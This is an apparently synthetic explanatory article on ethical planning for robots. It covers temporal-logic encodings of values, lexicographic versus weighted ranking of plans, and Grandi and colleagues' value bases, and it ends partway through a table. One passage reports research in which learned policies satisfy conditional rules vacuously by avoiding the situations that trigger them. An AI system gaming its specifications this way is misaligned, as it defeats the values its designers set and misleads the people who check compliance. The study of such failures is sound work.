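# Lexicographic and graded ranking of ethical values in robot planning

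## Plans, values and temporal logic

Ethical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence and robotics that deals with machines that must respect values, such as safety, fairness or courtesy, while carrying out a task. For example, a robot that delivers blood in a hospital should reach the right room, but its designers also want it to arrive on time without endangering or annoying anyone. Sometimes no plan achieves all of this, so the designers need to decide beforehand how the robot should choose among plans that each fail in some way.

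A robot with a lexicographic order over its values, also called strict priority, compares plans on the most important values first and uses lesser values only to break ties. A dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The main alternative is the weighted sum, in which the planner assigns each value a number and adds the numbers up. Both methods require a way to predict what a plan will bring about and a language exact enough for a computer to check whether the result respects a value.

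### What a planner does

A planner is a program that takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and computes a plan. The starting state lists the facts that are true at the outset, and any fact not listed counts as false. Each action has conditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and effects, which are the facts that the action makes true or false. The goal is a condition on the final state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Planners have used this scheme for decades, and *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) builds on it for robots that must also work out grasps and trajectories as they plan.

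The hospital robot comes from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), which describes actions with an action theory. For every action $a$ and every fact $p$, the theory contains two conditions, $\gamma^+(a,p)$ and $\gamma^-(a,p)$. If only $\gamma^+(a,p)$ holds when the robot performs $a$, $p$ is true in the next state; if only $\gamma^-(a,p)$ holds, $p$ is false. If both or neither hold, $p$ stays as it was. The robot finds a person standing in its way and has three available actions.

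| Action | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|
| move | destination, if the way is not blocked | nothing |
| ask (request passage and wait) | delayed | blocked |
| horn (sound a loud air-horn) | annoyed; also dangerous, if near the operating theatre | blocked |

The conditions here attach to effects, so the robot is free to try "move" while someone blocks it. Nothing changes if it does.

A plan and a starting state together determine a history, which is the finite sequence of states the robot passes through and the actions that lead from each to the next. Suppose the robot starts out blocked and far from the operating theatre. The plan "ask, move" takes it from {blocked} to {delayed} and then to {delayed, destination}. The plan "horn, move" takes it from {blocked} to {annoyed} and then to {annoyed, destination}. Both plans deliver the blood, but the first causes a delay and the second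 annoys a bystander. A plan of $k$ actions yields a history with $k+1$ states. This history is unique because Grandi and colleagues assume a single agent, a known environment that does not change by itself, and actions whose effects are certain, so judging a plan amounts to judging its history.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

A classical goal describes only the final state, but many values concern how the robot reaches it. Zaman and Neary mention a chemistry robot that has to turn on the fume cupboard before it starts a hazardous reaction. The final state may look the same whether or not it did so. Expressing such a value requires a language that can refer to the order of events, and the usual choice is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces ("trace" is another word for history). LTLf is based on LTL, a specification language for concurrent programs, which may run forever.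 *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) explains what changes when runs are finite.

The simplest formula is a single fact, such as "blocked", which is true at a moment if the state at that moment contains it. Connectives (not, and, or, implies) build larger formulas from smaller ones. Temporal operators relate one moment to others. The moments of a history run from 0 to $n$, and $i$ is the moment under consideration.

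- Next: $X\varphi$ is true at $i$ if $i<n$ and $\varphi$ is true at $i+1$. Example: from the kitchen, the robot goes straight on to the meeting room.
- Until: $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ is true at $i$ if $\varphi_2$ is true at some moment $j$ with $i\le j\le n$, and $\varphi_1$ is true at every moment from $i$ up to but excluding $j$. Example: the robot leaves the red block alone until it has placed the white one.
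- Eventually: $F\varphi$ is true at $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at some moment from $i$ to $n$. Example: a Mars rover sends its data to the central station at some point.
- Always: $G\varphi$ is true at $i$ if $\varphi$ is true at every moment from $i$ to $n$. Example: the robot never drives onto the epoxy floor, $G\neg\text{epoxy}$.

The kitchen and epoxy floor examples come from a tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, and the blocks and rover examples come from Zaman and Neary. The only temporal operators the language needs are next and until. "Eventually $\varphi$" abbreviates $\text{true}\;U\,\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" abbreviates $\neg F\neg\varphi$, meaning that $\varphi$ never fails. A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0.

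In the hospital, the history of "ask, move" satisfies $G\neg\text{annoyed}$ but violates $F(\text{destination}\wedge\neg\text{delayed})$, which means arriving without delay. The history of "horn, move" violates the first formula and satisfies the second. Both histories satisfy the robot's goal, $F\,\text{destination}$. Goals and values can therefore be written in the same language, and a planner can check them in the same way.

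A history is finite, so its last moment has no next moment, and "next" is false there whatever follows it in the formula. A robot under the instruction "always, if in the kitchen, then next in the meeting room" therefore violates it by finishing its plan in the kitchen. Replacing "next" with the weak next, $\neg X\neg\varphi$, allows this case because the weak next is always true at the last moment. "Until" is similarly strict. A robot that touches neither block violates the until-formula because the white block never reaches its place, even though the robot has not moved the red one too early.

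Tumova and colleagues write "always eventually in the kitchen", $GF\,\text{kitchen}$, for a robot that surveys the kitchen periodically. The formula has that meaning over an infinite run, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite history it holds exactly when the robot is in the kitchen at the last moment, so one visit at the end is enough. The reverse nesting, "eventually always", reduces to the same condition. $G(\text{request}\rightarrow F\,\text{response})$, where a connective separates the two operators, still means that a response follows each request, at once or later. The language cannot express some properties, such as a history having an even number of states.

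### Why several values conflict

When a robot has a single goal, either some plan reaches it or none does and the planner reports failure. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, observe that most of the literature on planning assumes a single goal. Several values add a third case, in which the robot can satisfy each value on its own but not all of them together. The blocked hospital robot is in this position because it must ask or sound the horn to get through. Asking delays it and the horn annoys somebody, so no plan avoids both annoyance and delay.

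Grandi and colleagues call a planning problem a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies every value. They use the term even when the values are not strictly moral, as with "do not leave doors open". The hospital conflict depends on the starting state: if nobody is in the way, the robot can move and satisfy every value. A physical conflict arises from the action theory and occurs from every starting state. A logical conflict occurs from every starting state and under every action theory, because the formulas contradict each other, as in "the door is always shut" and "the door is eventually open".

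*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) gives another example, in which a childcare robot hands out toys to two children. Each child should get at least one toy, nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and both children should end up with the same number. With two toys, the robot can meet all three requirements by giving one to each child. With only one toy, the robot can either give it to one child, which is unequal, or keep it, which is equal but leaves both children with nothing.

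Multiple objectives do not necessarily conflict. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu study objectives in tiers, for example "clean room A" and, above it, "clean room A and deliver package B". Any history that satisfies the harder objective also satisfies the easier one, so the tiers never conflict. Ethical values are seldom nested in this way, so they can conflict.

Zaman and Neary treat every value as a hard constraint and reject any plan that violates one. This is the natural choice for a safety rule that the robot can always keep. In a moral conflict, though, such a planner returns no plan, and the robot stands in the corridor with the blood, which is still a course of action. The problem is more acute for self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) has no notion of infeasibility, because every available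 outcome may be terrible and the vehicle must "choose the least catastrophic option".

Counting satisfied values is not enough to choose between plans either. Grandi and colleagues imagine a robot that can satisfy only one of two values, "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". The count is the same whichever one it satisfies.

### Two separate questions

To do better than counting, a designer has to make two independent decisions. The first is whether to rank the values by strict priority or by weights. The second is whether to measure the satisfaction of each value as yes or no, or by degree. The two decisions are easy to confuse because a given system usually combines a choice on each, and people argue for or against the combination.

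Censi and colleagues separate the severity of a violation from the priority of the rule in their rulebooks, a formalism they developed for the cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that assigns each possible outcome a number, zero for full compliance and more for worse violations. A separate ordering sets the priority among rules. Their example is a speed limit of 45 km/h. A naive rule gives 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. A second version gives the seconds spent above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by the largest excess in km/h. If one car does 46 km/h for two seconds and another does 90 km/h for ten minutes, the naive rule scores both 1, the second version scores them 2 and 600, and the third scores them 2 and 27,000. The speed limit can rank below collision avoidance under all three measures.

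The ranking can also vary while the measure stays fixed. *Exploiting MaxSAT for Preference-Based Planning* (Juma, Hsu and McIlraith, 2011) assigns weights to yes-or-no preferences about a plan's final state. In one of its examples, a preference about delivery time has weight 10 and one about location has weight 5. The planner minimises the total weight of the preferences it violates, so if it cannot satisfy both, it gives up the location. But it would give up the delivery time if that were the only way to satisfy three preferences of weight 5.

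Grandi, Lorini and Parker decided against weights because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never override safety. This reason applies only to how values are ranked. It doesn't support treating safety or politeness as either satisfied or not, which their system also does.

| | Each value yes or no | Each value by degree |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | "Never dangerous" ranks above "never annoying" for the hospital robot (Grandi and colleagues) | The severity of collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above the severity of collisions that others cause (Censi and colleagues) |
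| Weights | A missed delivery time costs 10 and a wrong location costs 5 (Juma and colleagues) | Two rules of equal rank merge into one score, $a\,r_1+b\,r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are amounts of violation (Censi and colleagues) |

Values can also be ranked in ways that the two rows do not cover. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) treats weighting as the case where rules are equally important, and lexicographic ranking as the case where they have a complete order of priority. It also allows rules that nobody has ranked against each other, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals. Another way to measure compliance is signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf for continuous quantities, which assigns a number to how far a history satisfies or violates a formula.

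Grandi and colleagues belong in the upper left cell, with a value base (the robot's values sorted into levels of priority) made up of LTLf formulas. They acknowledge that their system is less able to express values that a plan tends to satisfy by degree rather than wholly or not at all. For example, the hospital robot could follow the plan "horn, move" or the plan "horn, horn, move", in which it sounds the horn again at a person who has already stepped aside. The first blast violates $G\neg\text{annoyed}$, and the second cannot violate it any further. Away from the operating theatre, the two plans satisfy exactly the same values, so they rank equally, however many blasts the robot adds. The same problem arises with delay, because "delayed" is equally true after one request or ten, and with fairness, because a robot violates equality whether it divides seven toys four to three or six to one.

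A yes-or-no value thus stops guiding the robot once a violation is certain, and in a moral conflict at least one violation is always certain. Censi and colleagues design their rules for this situation. Their rule against hitting people measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still reduces the violation when a car can no longer avoid a collision.

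## Writing an ethical value as a formula

To make a planner respect a value, a designer has to turn a sentence such as "share the toys fairly" into a formula that every history either satisfies or violates. The designer first picks the facts and actions that the formula mentions, then the temporal operators that specify when they matter. In Grandi and colleagues' example of a childcare robot, the three values need different choices at both steps.

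### Sharing toys

The example has three agents, the robot Rob and the children Adam and Beth, and up to four toys. A fact has the form $\text{Has}(j,A)$, meaning that agent $j$ has toy $A$. An agent can do nothing or attempt $\text{Move}(j,l,A)$, which takes toy $A$ from agent $j$ to agent $l$. The language also has action atoms $\text{do}(i,a)$, which are true at a moment if agent $i$ performs action $a$ at that moment. No action follows the last moment, so all action atoms are false there.

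Subsistence means that each child gets at least one toy. LTLf has no numbers, so the designer spells out a count as a list of possibilities:

$$\text{AtLeast}(j,n)=\bigvee_{I\subseteq T,\ |I|=n}\ \bigwedge_{A\in I}\text{Has}(j,A)$$

Here $T$ is the set of toys, and the formula is true if some group of $n$ toys all belong to $j$. With two toys, $\text{AtLeast}(\text{Adam},1)$ means "Adam has toy 1 or Adam has toy 2", and $\text{AtLeast}(\text{Adam},2)$ means "Adam has toy 1 and Adam has toy 2". Subsistence consists of two formulas, $FG\,\text{AtLeast}(\text{Adam},1)$ and $FG\,\text{AtLeast}(\text{Beth},1)$.

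Equality uses the same counts. The children have equal shares if, for some number $n$, both have at least $n$ toys and neither has $n+1$:

$$\text{EqShare}=\bigvee_{n=0}^{|T|}\ \bigwedge_{j\in\{\text{Adam},\text{Beth}\}}\big(\text{AtLeast}(j,n)\wedge\neg\text{AtLeast}(j,n+1)\big)$$

The value itself is $FG\,\text{EqShare}$. Because $n$ can be 0, two children with no toys count as equal.

Property means that nobody takes a toy from somebody else, although agents may give away their own:

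$$G\bigwedge_{i\neq j,\ j\neq l,\ A\in T}\neg\text{do}(i,\text{Move}(j,l,A))$$

The temporal operators are easiest to check against a history. Suppose Rob starts with two toys and gives one to each child.

| Moment | Adam has | Beth has | Each child has a toy | Equal shares | Rob's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing | no | yes | give toy 1 to Adam |
| 1 | toy 1 | nothing | no | no | give toy 2 to Beth |
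| 2 | toy 1 | toy 2 | yes | yes | none |

This plan violates "always equal", $G\,\text{EqShare}$, because the shares are unequal at moment 1, when Rob has handed out only one toy. "Eventually equal", $F\,\text{EqShare}$, is too weak. It is already satisfied at moment 0, when neither child has anything, so Rob could then give both toys to Adam without violating it. The designer wants equality at the end, which $FG\,\text{EqShare}$ requires, because at the last moment of a finite history "always" covers only that moment. An infinite run has no last moment, and Tumova and colleagues use the same pattern there for stability, meaning that something holds forever from some point on.

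By contrast, a violation of an "always not" formula cannot be undone. If Rob takes a toy from Beth and hands it back a moment later, the final state is the same as if he had left her alone, but the history still violates the property formula.

Subsistence and equality are about outcomes, while property forbids a kind of action. Philosophers associate values about outcomes with consequentialism and prohibitions on actions with deontology, and Grandi and colleagues note that their language can express both. It needs action atoms to do so, because the states before and after are the same whether Beth gives toy 1 to Adam or Rob takes it from her and gives it to Adam. A formula that mentions only who has what cannot distinguish the gift from the theft. The property formula also covers every agent, so Adam can violate it by snatching a toy whatever Rob does. This complicates planning when Rob does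 not know what the children will do.

Small differences in how a value is written as a formula can change what the robot does. Suppose Rob has only one toy and subsistence ranks highest, followed by property and then equality. Giving the toy to Beth satisfies one of the two subsistence formulas and keeping it satisfies neither, so Rob gives it away. If the designer had kept the same values in the same order but joined the two subsistence formulas with "and", giving and keeping would both violate the combined formula. They would also tie on property, so the choice would depend on equality, and Rob would keep the toy.

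### Closing doors

Many values apply only once something has happened, for example "close a door after opening it". The standard pattern for this is $G(\text{request}\rightarrow F\,\text{response})$, which suggests

$$G(\text{do}(\text{Rob},\text{open})\rightarrow F\,\text{closed}).$$

This formula is useless because Rob can satisfy it by opening the door and walking away. The door is still closed at the moment when Rob opens it, and "eventually" includes the present moment.

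Replacing the action with a fact gives $G(\neg\text{closed}\rightarrow F\,\text{closed})$. On a finite history this is true exactly when the door is closed at the end, so Rob must also shut doors that other people left open. To cover only the doors that Rob opens, the designer can keep the action and insert a "next", so that $F$ applies from the following moment: $G(\text{do}(\text{Rob},\text{open})\rightarrow XF\,\text{closed})$.

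| What Rob does | $G(\text{do}(\text{Rob},\text{open})\rightarrow F\,\text{closed})$ | $G(\neg\text{closed}\rightarrow F\,\text{closed})$ | $G(\text{do}(\text{Rob},\text{open})\rightarrow XF\,\text{closed})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the door, then closes it | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| opens the door and leaves it open | satisfied | violated | violated |
| finds the door open and leaves it | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
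| never touches a closed door | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

### Empty satisfaction

In the last row of the table, Rob satisfies the value without closing any doors. A conditional formula is true of any history in which its condition never arises, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This is harmless for doors, since a robot that opens none has none to close, but it can be a problem for a care robot with the value "whenever a patient asks for water, bring some", because the robot can comply by staying where no patient can ask.

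Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured vacuous satisfaction in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. In one task, an agent crossing a grid that represents a frozen lake must reach the goal, avoid the holes and satisfy $G(\text{act}\rightarrow F\,\text{reset})$, which means that if it steps on the "act" square, it must visit the "reset" square afterwards. One eight-move route passes through both squares, and another of the same length avoids "act" altogether. To tell such routes apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with something impossible, which turns the clause into $G\neg\text{act}$. If a successful run still satisfies the formula after this change, the reset requirement made no difference to that run. A policy's vacuity is the proportion of its successful runs that still satisfy the changed formula.

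Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three kinds of reward. The 50 policies rewarded only at the end, for satisfying the formula, had an average vacuity 0.237 higher than that of other policies with matching success and task reward (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325), and 44 of them were above their comparison group. Policies also rewarded along the way, for getting closer to satisfying the formula, had a vacuity 0.165 below their comparison group. The map did not force these differences, because a route that used the reset square was just as good.

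In a taxi task, a maintenance warning was supposed to trigger a visit to a particular location. Every learned policy avoided the warning, so the requirement never took effect. An office task allowed the agent to collect coffee and mail in either order, and each order went unused in about half of the runs. This seems harmless, since the formula permitted either order.

These were small grids and learned policies, but a planner is equally free to return any plan whose history satisfies the formulas. A value receives the same credit in a value base whether the robot honoured it or avoided situations where it applied. Requiring the condition to occur would be a poor remedy, because Rob would then have to open doors in order to close them. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the condition to arise. For the care robot, a designer could also add a separate value requiring that patients can always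 reach the robot.

### What the atomic facts leave open

The temporal operators have exact definitions, but the atomic facts get their truth values from outside the logic. One of the atomic propositions that Tumova and colleagues mention is "The robot is at a safe distance from a human". It is easy to put "always" in front of this proposition, but the formula doesn't specify how many centimetres are safe, for whom or at what speed, which is the hard part to decide. In the hospital example, whoever decides what counts as "near the operating theatre" also decides what "never dangerous" permits. Equality also involves such a judgement, since it is measured by counting toys, so a child with a bicycle and a child with a broken car have equal shares.

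Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much such a choice can matter. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells and must keep it out of the centre cell. "In the centre cell" may refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and the rule may apply to the whole path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest. They scored the same 400 runs of their rule-following robot under each reading. The robot complied in 97.8% of runs if only the midpoint at rest counted, and in 65.5% if any part of the cube counted anywhere along the path. A legislator who wrote the rule would probably never learn that an engineer had chosen between these readings.

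Even after someone settles what a fact means, the robot has to perceive whether it is true. The predicted and actual positions of the cube differed by 3.1 cm on average, about a quarter of a cell. One rule required the robot to push the cube out of the centre cell if it ended up there. This duty took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else.

### How well people read temporal formulas

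Other people could catch a designer's mistakes if they could read the formulas. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic as intuitive to humans but cites two user studies that cast doubt on this. Both studies used signal temporal logic rather than LTLf.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Given a map and a specification, they had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every route satisfying it would win, whether some route satisfying it would lose, or whether no route could satisfy it. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid"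 every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants did tend to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed a loss. This is the worse kind of error for ethical values, because it means overlooking a harmful plan that the formula allows. The format of the specification (formula, indented English or decision tree) made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong.

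*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants answered ten cases with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group simply answered. The other two groups first had to draw routes that satisfied the specification, and one of these received automatic feedback on whether the routes did so. Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing, and 67% with drawing and feedback. The differences were not statistically significant.

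Halder and colleagues reply that in engineering practice, experts write the formulas or engineers derive them from data. That is a fair answer to a study of mostly untrained readers, but experts make mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tested LTLf itself on two years of students in a specialist course and on people at a research symposium about finite-trace logics. When translating English sentences into formulas, the two student groups got 21% and 25% of their answers wrong, and the symposium group got 34% wrong. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the symposium group answered a random selection of the questions and many of them had only 15 minutes. Still, the sentences were about three coloured lights, a much simpler setting than a hospital. Checking whether a given history satisfies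 a formula was much easier, with error rates between 2% and 8%.

Some of the errors would be serious in a formula for an ethical value. For "red is on exactly once", 14 people wrote a formula like $F(\text{red}\wedge XG\neg\text{red})$, which requires red to go off for good at some point but allows it to come on any number of times before that. If a designer made the same mistake with "sound the horn exactly once", the robot could sound it repeatedly. Another formula, $G(\text{red}\rightarrow X(\neg\text{red}\wedge X\,\text{red}))$, requires every red light to be followed by another two moments later. This can't continue forever in a finite history, so the formula is satisfied only if red never comes on. Seven answers got this wrong.

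### Where the formulas come from

Grandi and colleagues deliberately leave open whether people impose the values or the agent learns them, and they offer no general method for translating values into LTLf. Other researchers have built tools for parts of this translation. Tumova and colleagues list systems that accept a restricted form of English, systems with graphical interfaces, and programs that learn formulas from demonstrations of good behaviour, sometimes together with bad behaviour. Demonstrations save people from writing formulas, but they can fail to identify a conditional value. If nobody in the examples opens a door, the examples fit "close doors after opening them" and "never open doors" equally well.

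Language models can now translate ordinary English directly into formulas. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) pairs each of 1,475 formulas with four English versions, and counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference formula. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the input also includes an English definition of every atomic proposition. Such tests cover the step from a clear sentence to a formula, after somebody has decided what "dangerous" means and which formula is right. For an ethical value, most of the work is in making those decisions.

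A hospital manager who asks a language model for a formula has no reference answer to compare it with. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses this by having the models write a short explanation that links each part of the sentence to a part of the formula, which may help people notice a missing condition. However, participants in the study by Siu and colleagues preferred English text to formulas but did no better with it, which gives some reason for caution.

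Laws are another attractive source because legislators have already debated the wording. The robot arm of Waldner and colleagues follows a few invented laws written in defeasible deontic logic, a language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. The centre cell is off limits, but a green sign overrides the ban and permits entry. When the sign is yellow, the robot must first take the cube to a checkpoint. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre. Otherwise it turns red, and the robot must stop.

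Before each push, the system predicts where various pushes would leave the cube and derives the atomic facts from each prediction. The rules determine which cells are off limits, and the planner discards any push that would put the cube in one of them. The robot carries out one push, then plans again. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of the 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without the laws. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%. With perfect perception instead of the margin, compliance was 93%, so most of the violations came from misjudged facts rather than the legal reasoning.

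Waldner and colleagues chose this logic because it represents exceptions, duties and violations explicitly. LTLf can express some of these indirectly. A designer can write an exception into the formula, as in $G(\text{centre}\rightarrow\text{green})$, but must rewrite the formula for each new exception, whereas in the legal language one adds a rule. The duty to leave the centre after entering it illegally can be a second value, $FG\neg\text{centre}$, which still guides the robot after it violates the ban.

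But priority means something different in the two approaches. When the green sign overrides the ban, the ban no longer applies, so a robot that enters the centre violates nothing. In a value base, a robot that sacrifices a lower value for a higher one still violates the lower one.

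## Ranking plans by levels of priority

A robot in a moral conflict violates at least one of its values whatever it does, so its designer has to decide which values it should keep. Grandi and colleagues sort the values into levels of priority. They first work out what it could mean for the robot to give up as little as possible, and find that this requirement alone is not enough.

### Giving up as little as possible

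Someone who cannot honour all of her values can set some aside until the rest are compatible. Grandi and colleagues call the remaining values a contraction, meaning a subset that some plan satisfies in full. Every plan generates a contraction, which is the set of values it satisfies. If the blocked hospital robot stands still, it generates the contraction "never dangerous, never annoyed".

Since even useless plans generate contractions, the robot needs a way to pick out the good ones. A contraction is minimal if it sacrifices as little as possible, which can mean two things:

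- Minimal by inclusion: no other contraction contains all the same values and at least one more.
- Minimal by counting: no other contraction contains a larger number of values.

Any contraction that is minimal by counting is also minimal by inclusion, because adding a value would raise the count, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the hospital robot is near the operating theatre and its goals are treated as values. The plan "ask, move" satisfies three formulas: never dangerous, never annoyed, and reaching the destination. The plan "horn, move" satisfies two: reaching the destination, and reaching it without delay. No plan satisfies all the formulas in either set plus another one, so both are minimal by inclusion, but only "ask, move" is minimal by counting.

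The inclusion and counting tests both reject standing still, because asking is just as safe and polite and also delivers the blood. They fail in the choice between "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open". Neither contraction contains the other, and counting does not separate them either, so both tests accept killing somebody to shut the door. A similar problem arises when the childcare robot Rob has only one toy. He can satisfy the property value together with Adam's subsistence, Beth's subsistence or equality. The three resulting contractions have two formulas each, and all pass both tests. The tests depend only on which values a plan satisfies, not on how important each value is.

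### Values that only break ties

Grandi and colleagues supply the missing information with an idea from the philosopher Isaac Levi. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi rejects the assumption that an agent always has a single ranking of its values. People often have to choose before they have settled how their values compare, and a rational choice then only has to be what Levi calls "admissible", not the best one.

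Levi calls values "value commitments", and he includes professional obligations, economic interests and personal ideals as well as moral principles. A commitment usually ranks some options and leaves others unranked. In one of Levi's examples, Jones owes Smith money and can repay her in cash, by cheque or not at all. His obligation ranks both forms of repayment above not repaying, but it does not rank cash against cheque. Levi insists that this is different from ranking them as equal.

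Something else, such as Jones having no cash on him, can then settle the matter. Levi (2004), in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, considers an agent with several equally good options, like the ass between two bales of hay in the old puzzle. No choice would be wrong, but the agent may still want guidance. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief* gives an example of such guidance from Levi's account of choice under uncertainty, in which secondary considerations of security break ties between options.

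Shutting doors could likewise matter only when a robot is choosing between plans that do equally well at not killing anyone. A designer can express this by putting not killing on a higher level than shutting doors.

### Inclusion and counting

A value base is a sequence of sets of formulas, $\overline{\Omega}=(\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_m)$, with the most important values in $\Omega_1$. Let $S_k(\pi)$ be the set of values in $\Omega_k$ that plan $\pi$ satisfies from the given starting state. Grandi and colleagues define two ways of comparing plans $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

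- By inclusion: go to the first level $k$ where $S_k(\pi_1)\neq S_k(\pi_2)$. Plan $\pi_2$ is better if $S_k(\pi_1)\subset S_k(\pi_2)$, meaning that it satisfies everything $\pi_1$ satisfies on that level and something more.
- By counting: go to the first level $k$ where $|S_k(\pi_1)|\neq|S_k(\pi_2)|$. Plan $\pi_2$ is better if its number is larger.

If there is no such level, the plans are equally good. With "do not kill humans" on level 1 and "do not leave the door open" on level 2, both criteria rank a plan that leaves the door open above one that kills a human. They would do so even if level 2 contained a hundred other values that only killing could satisfy.

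The inclusion has to be strict. A shorter version of the paper by Grandi and colleagues prints $\subseteq$ instead of $\subset$. Read literally, this would make the lower levels irrelevant, because two plans with the same values on level 1 would each count as at least as good as the other, regardless of their values on lower levels.

The two criteria can disagree only when a level contains more than one value. Suppose Rob has one toy, both children want it, and Adam asked first. The designer adds a fourth level, "whoever asked first gets a toy", to the levels for subsistence, property and equality.

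| Level | Give the toy to Adam | Give the toy to Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subsistence (two formulas) | satisfies Adam's | satisfies Beth's |
| 2. Property | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3. Equality | violated | violated |
| 4. Whoever asked first gets a toy | satisfied | violated |

When the plans are ranked by counting, they tie on the first three levels, and Adam gets the toy because of the fourth. Ranking by inclusion stops at level 1, where the two plans satisfy different subsistence formulas and neither set of satisfied formulas contains the other. The plans are therefore incomparable, and Rob may give the toy to either child.

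This is a strange result for a method that is supposed to have tiebreakers. When Grandi and colleagues introduce the levels, they say that a lower one comes into play whenever those above "cannot deliver a verdict". That description fits the case of Adam and Beth, but under the definition, the comparison moves to a lower level only if the sets above are identical.

The stricter definition is justified, though, because preferences might run in a circle if plans that are incomparable at one level were compared at the next. Suppose level 1 contains the values $x$, $y$ and $z$, and level 2 contains $u$ and $v$.

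| Plan | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $u$, $v$ |
| B | $y$ | $u$ |
| C | $x$, $z$ | none |

C beats A on level 1. A and B are incomparable there, as are B and C, so under the looser rule level 2 would put A above B and B above C. Each plan would then lose to another. A designer can avoid this cycle by first discarding dominated plans, in this case A, and then using level 2 to choose B over C. This two-step procedure is closer to Levi's, which uses secondary considerations to choose among options that are already admissible.

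Unlike inclusion, counting can compare any two plans on a level. It also never reverses a ranking made by inclusion, because a set has more members than any smaller set it contains. But counting gives every value on a level equal weight, so two values can outweigh a third, and the result depends on how the designer divides the values into formulas. Suppose a level has two values, "never annoy anyone" and "keep the doors shut". A plan that satisfies only the first ties with a plan that satisfies only the second. If the designer replaces the first value with separate formulas for patients, nurses and visitors, a plan that annoys nobody but leaves the doors open beats a plan that keeps them shut but annoys all three groups by three to one, although shut doors matter as much as before. Inclusion leaves the two plans incomparable under either wording.

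Grandi and colleagues see incomparability as potentially useful in ethical dilemmas. It at least shows that the designer has not settled a question, which a robot with time to spare could refer to a person. Counting would instead settle the question according to how the values happen to be worded. A robot that must act immediately still needs a way to choose, so a designer who uses inclusion has to add one.

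Under both criteria, a plan that no other plan beats always generates a contraction that is minimal by inclusion. Levels of priority therefore select among the contractions that give up as little as possible. In the hospital example, no ordering of the four formulas could make standing still the best plan, because asking satisfies every formula that standing still satisfies and also delivers the blood. In the toy example, keeping the toy generates a minimal contraction, and it becomes the best plan if the designer puts equality on level 1.

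### The hospital robot at work

The blood-delivery robot has two values and two goals. Grandi and colleagues write them as follows:

$$\Omega_1=\{G\neg\text{dangerous}\},\qquad \Omega_2=\{G\neg\text{annoyed}\}$$

$$\Omega_D=\{F\,\text{destination},\ F(\text{destination}\wedge\neg\text{delayed})\}$$

Their paper misprints the definition of "always $\varphi$" as $\neg(\text{true}\;U\,\varphi)$, which means that $\varphi$ is never true. Under that definition, the robot's most important value would require it to be dangerous at every moment. The example works with the correct definition, $\neg(\text{true}\;U\,\neg\varphi)$.

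The set $\Omega_D$ is separate because Grandi and colleagues distinguish values, which promote the good of society, from the agent's own goals or desires. They follow theories in philosophy and economics on which the two compete. An agent's degree of morality, $\mu$, expresses how far it puts its values ahead of its goals. It is a whole number from 1 to $m+1$, where $m$ is the number of levels in the value base, and it gives the level at which the goals enter:

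$$\Omega_1,\ \dots,\ \Omega_{\mu-1},\ \Omega_D,\ \Omega_\mu,\ \dots,\ \Omega_m$$

The values from level $\mu$ onwards each move down one level to make room for the goals. The planner then treats them like any other level. With two levels of values, the goals come last at degree 3, between safety and politeness at degree 2, and first at degree 1.

Suppose again that somebody is blocking the robot. Asking the person to move causes a delay, while sounding the horn annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre.

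| Formula | "ask, move", anywhere | "horn, move", far from the theatre | "horn, move", near the theatre |
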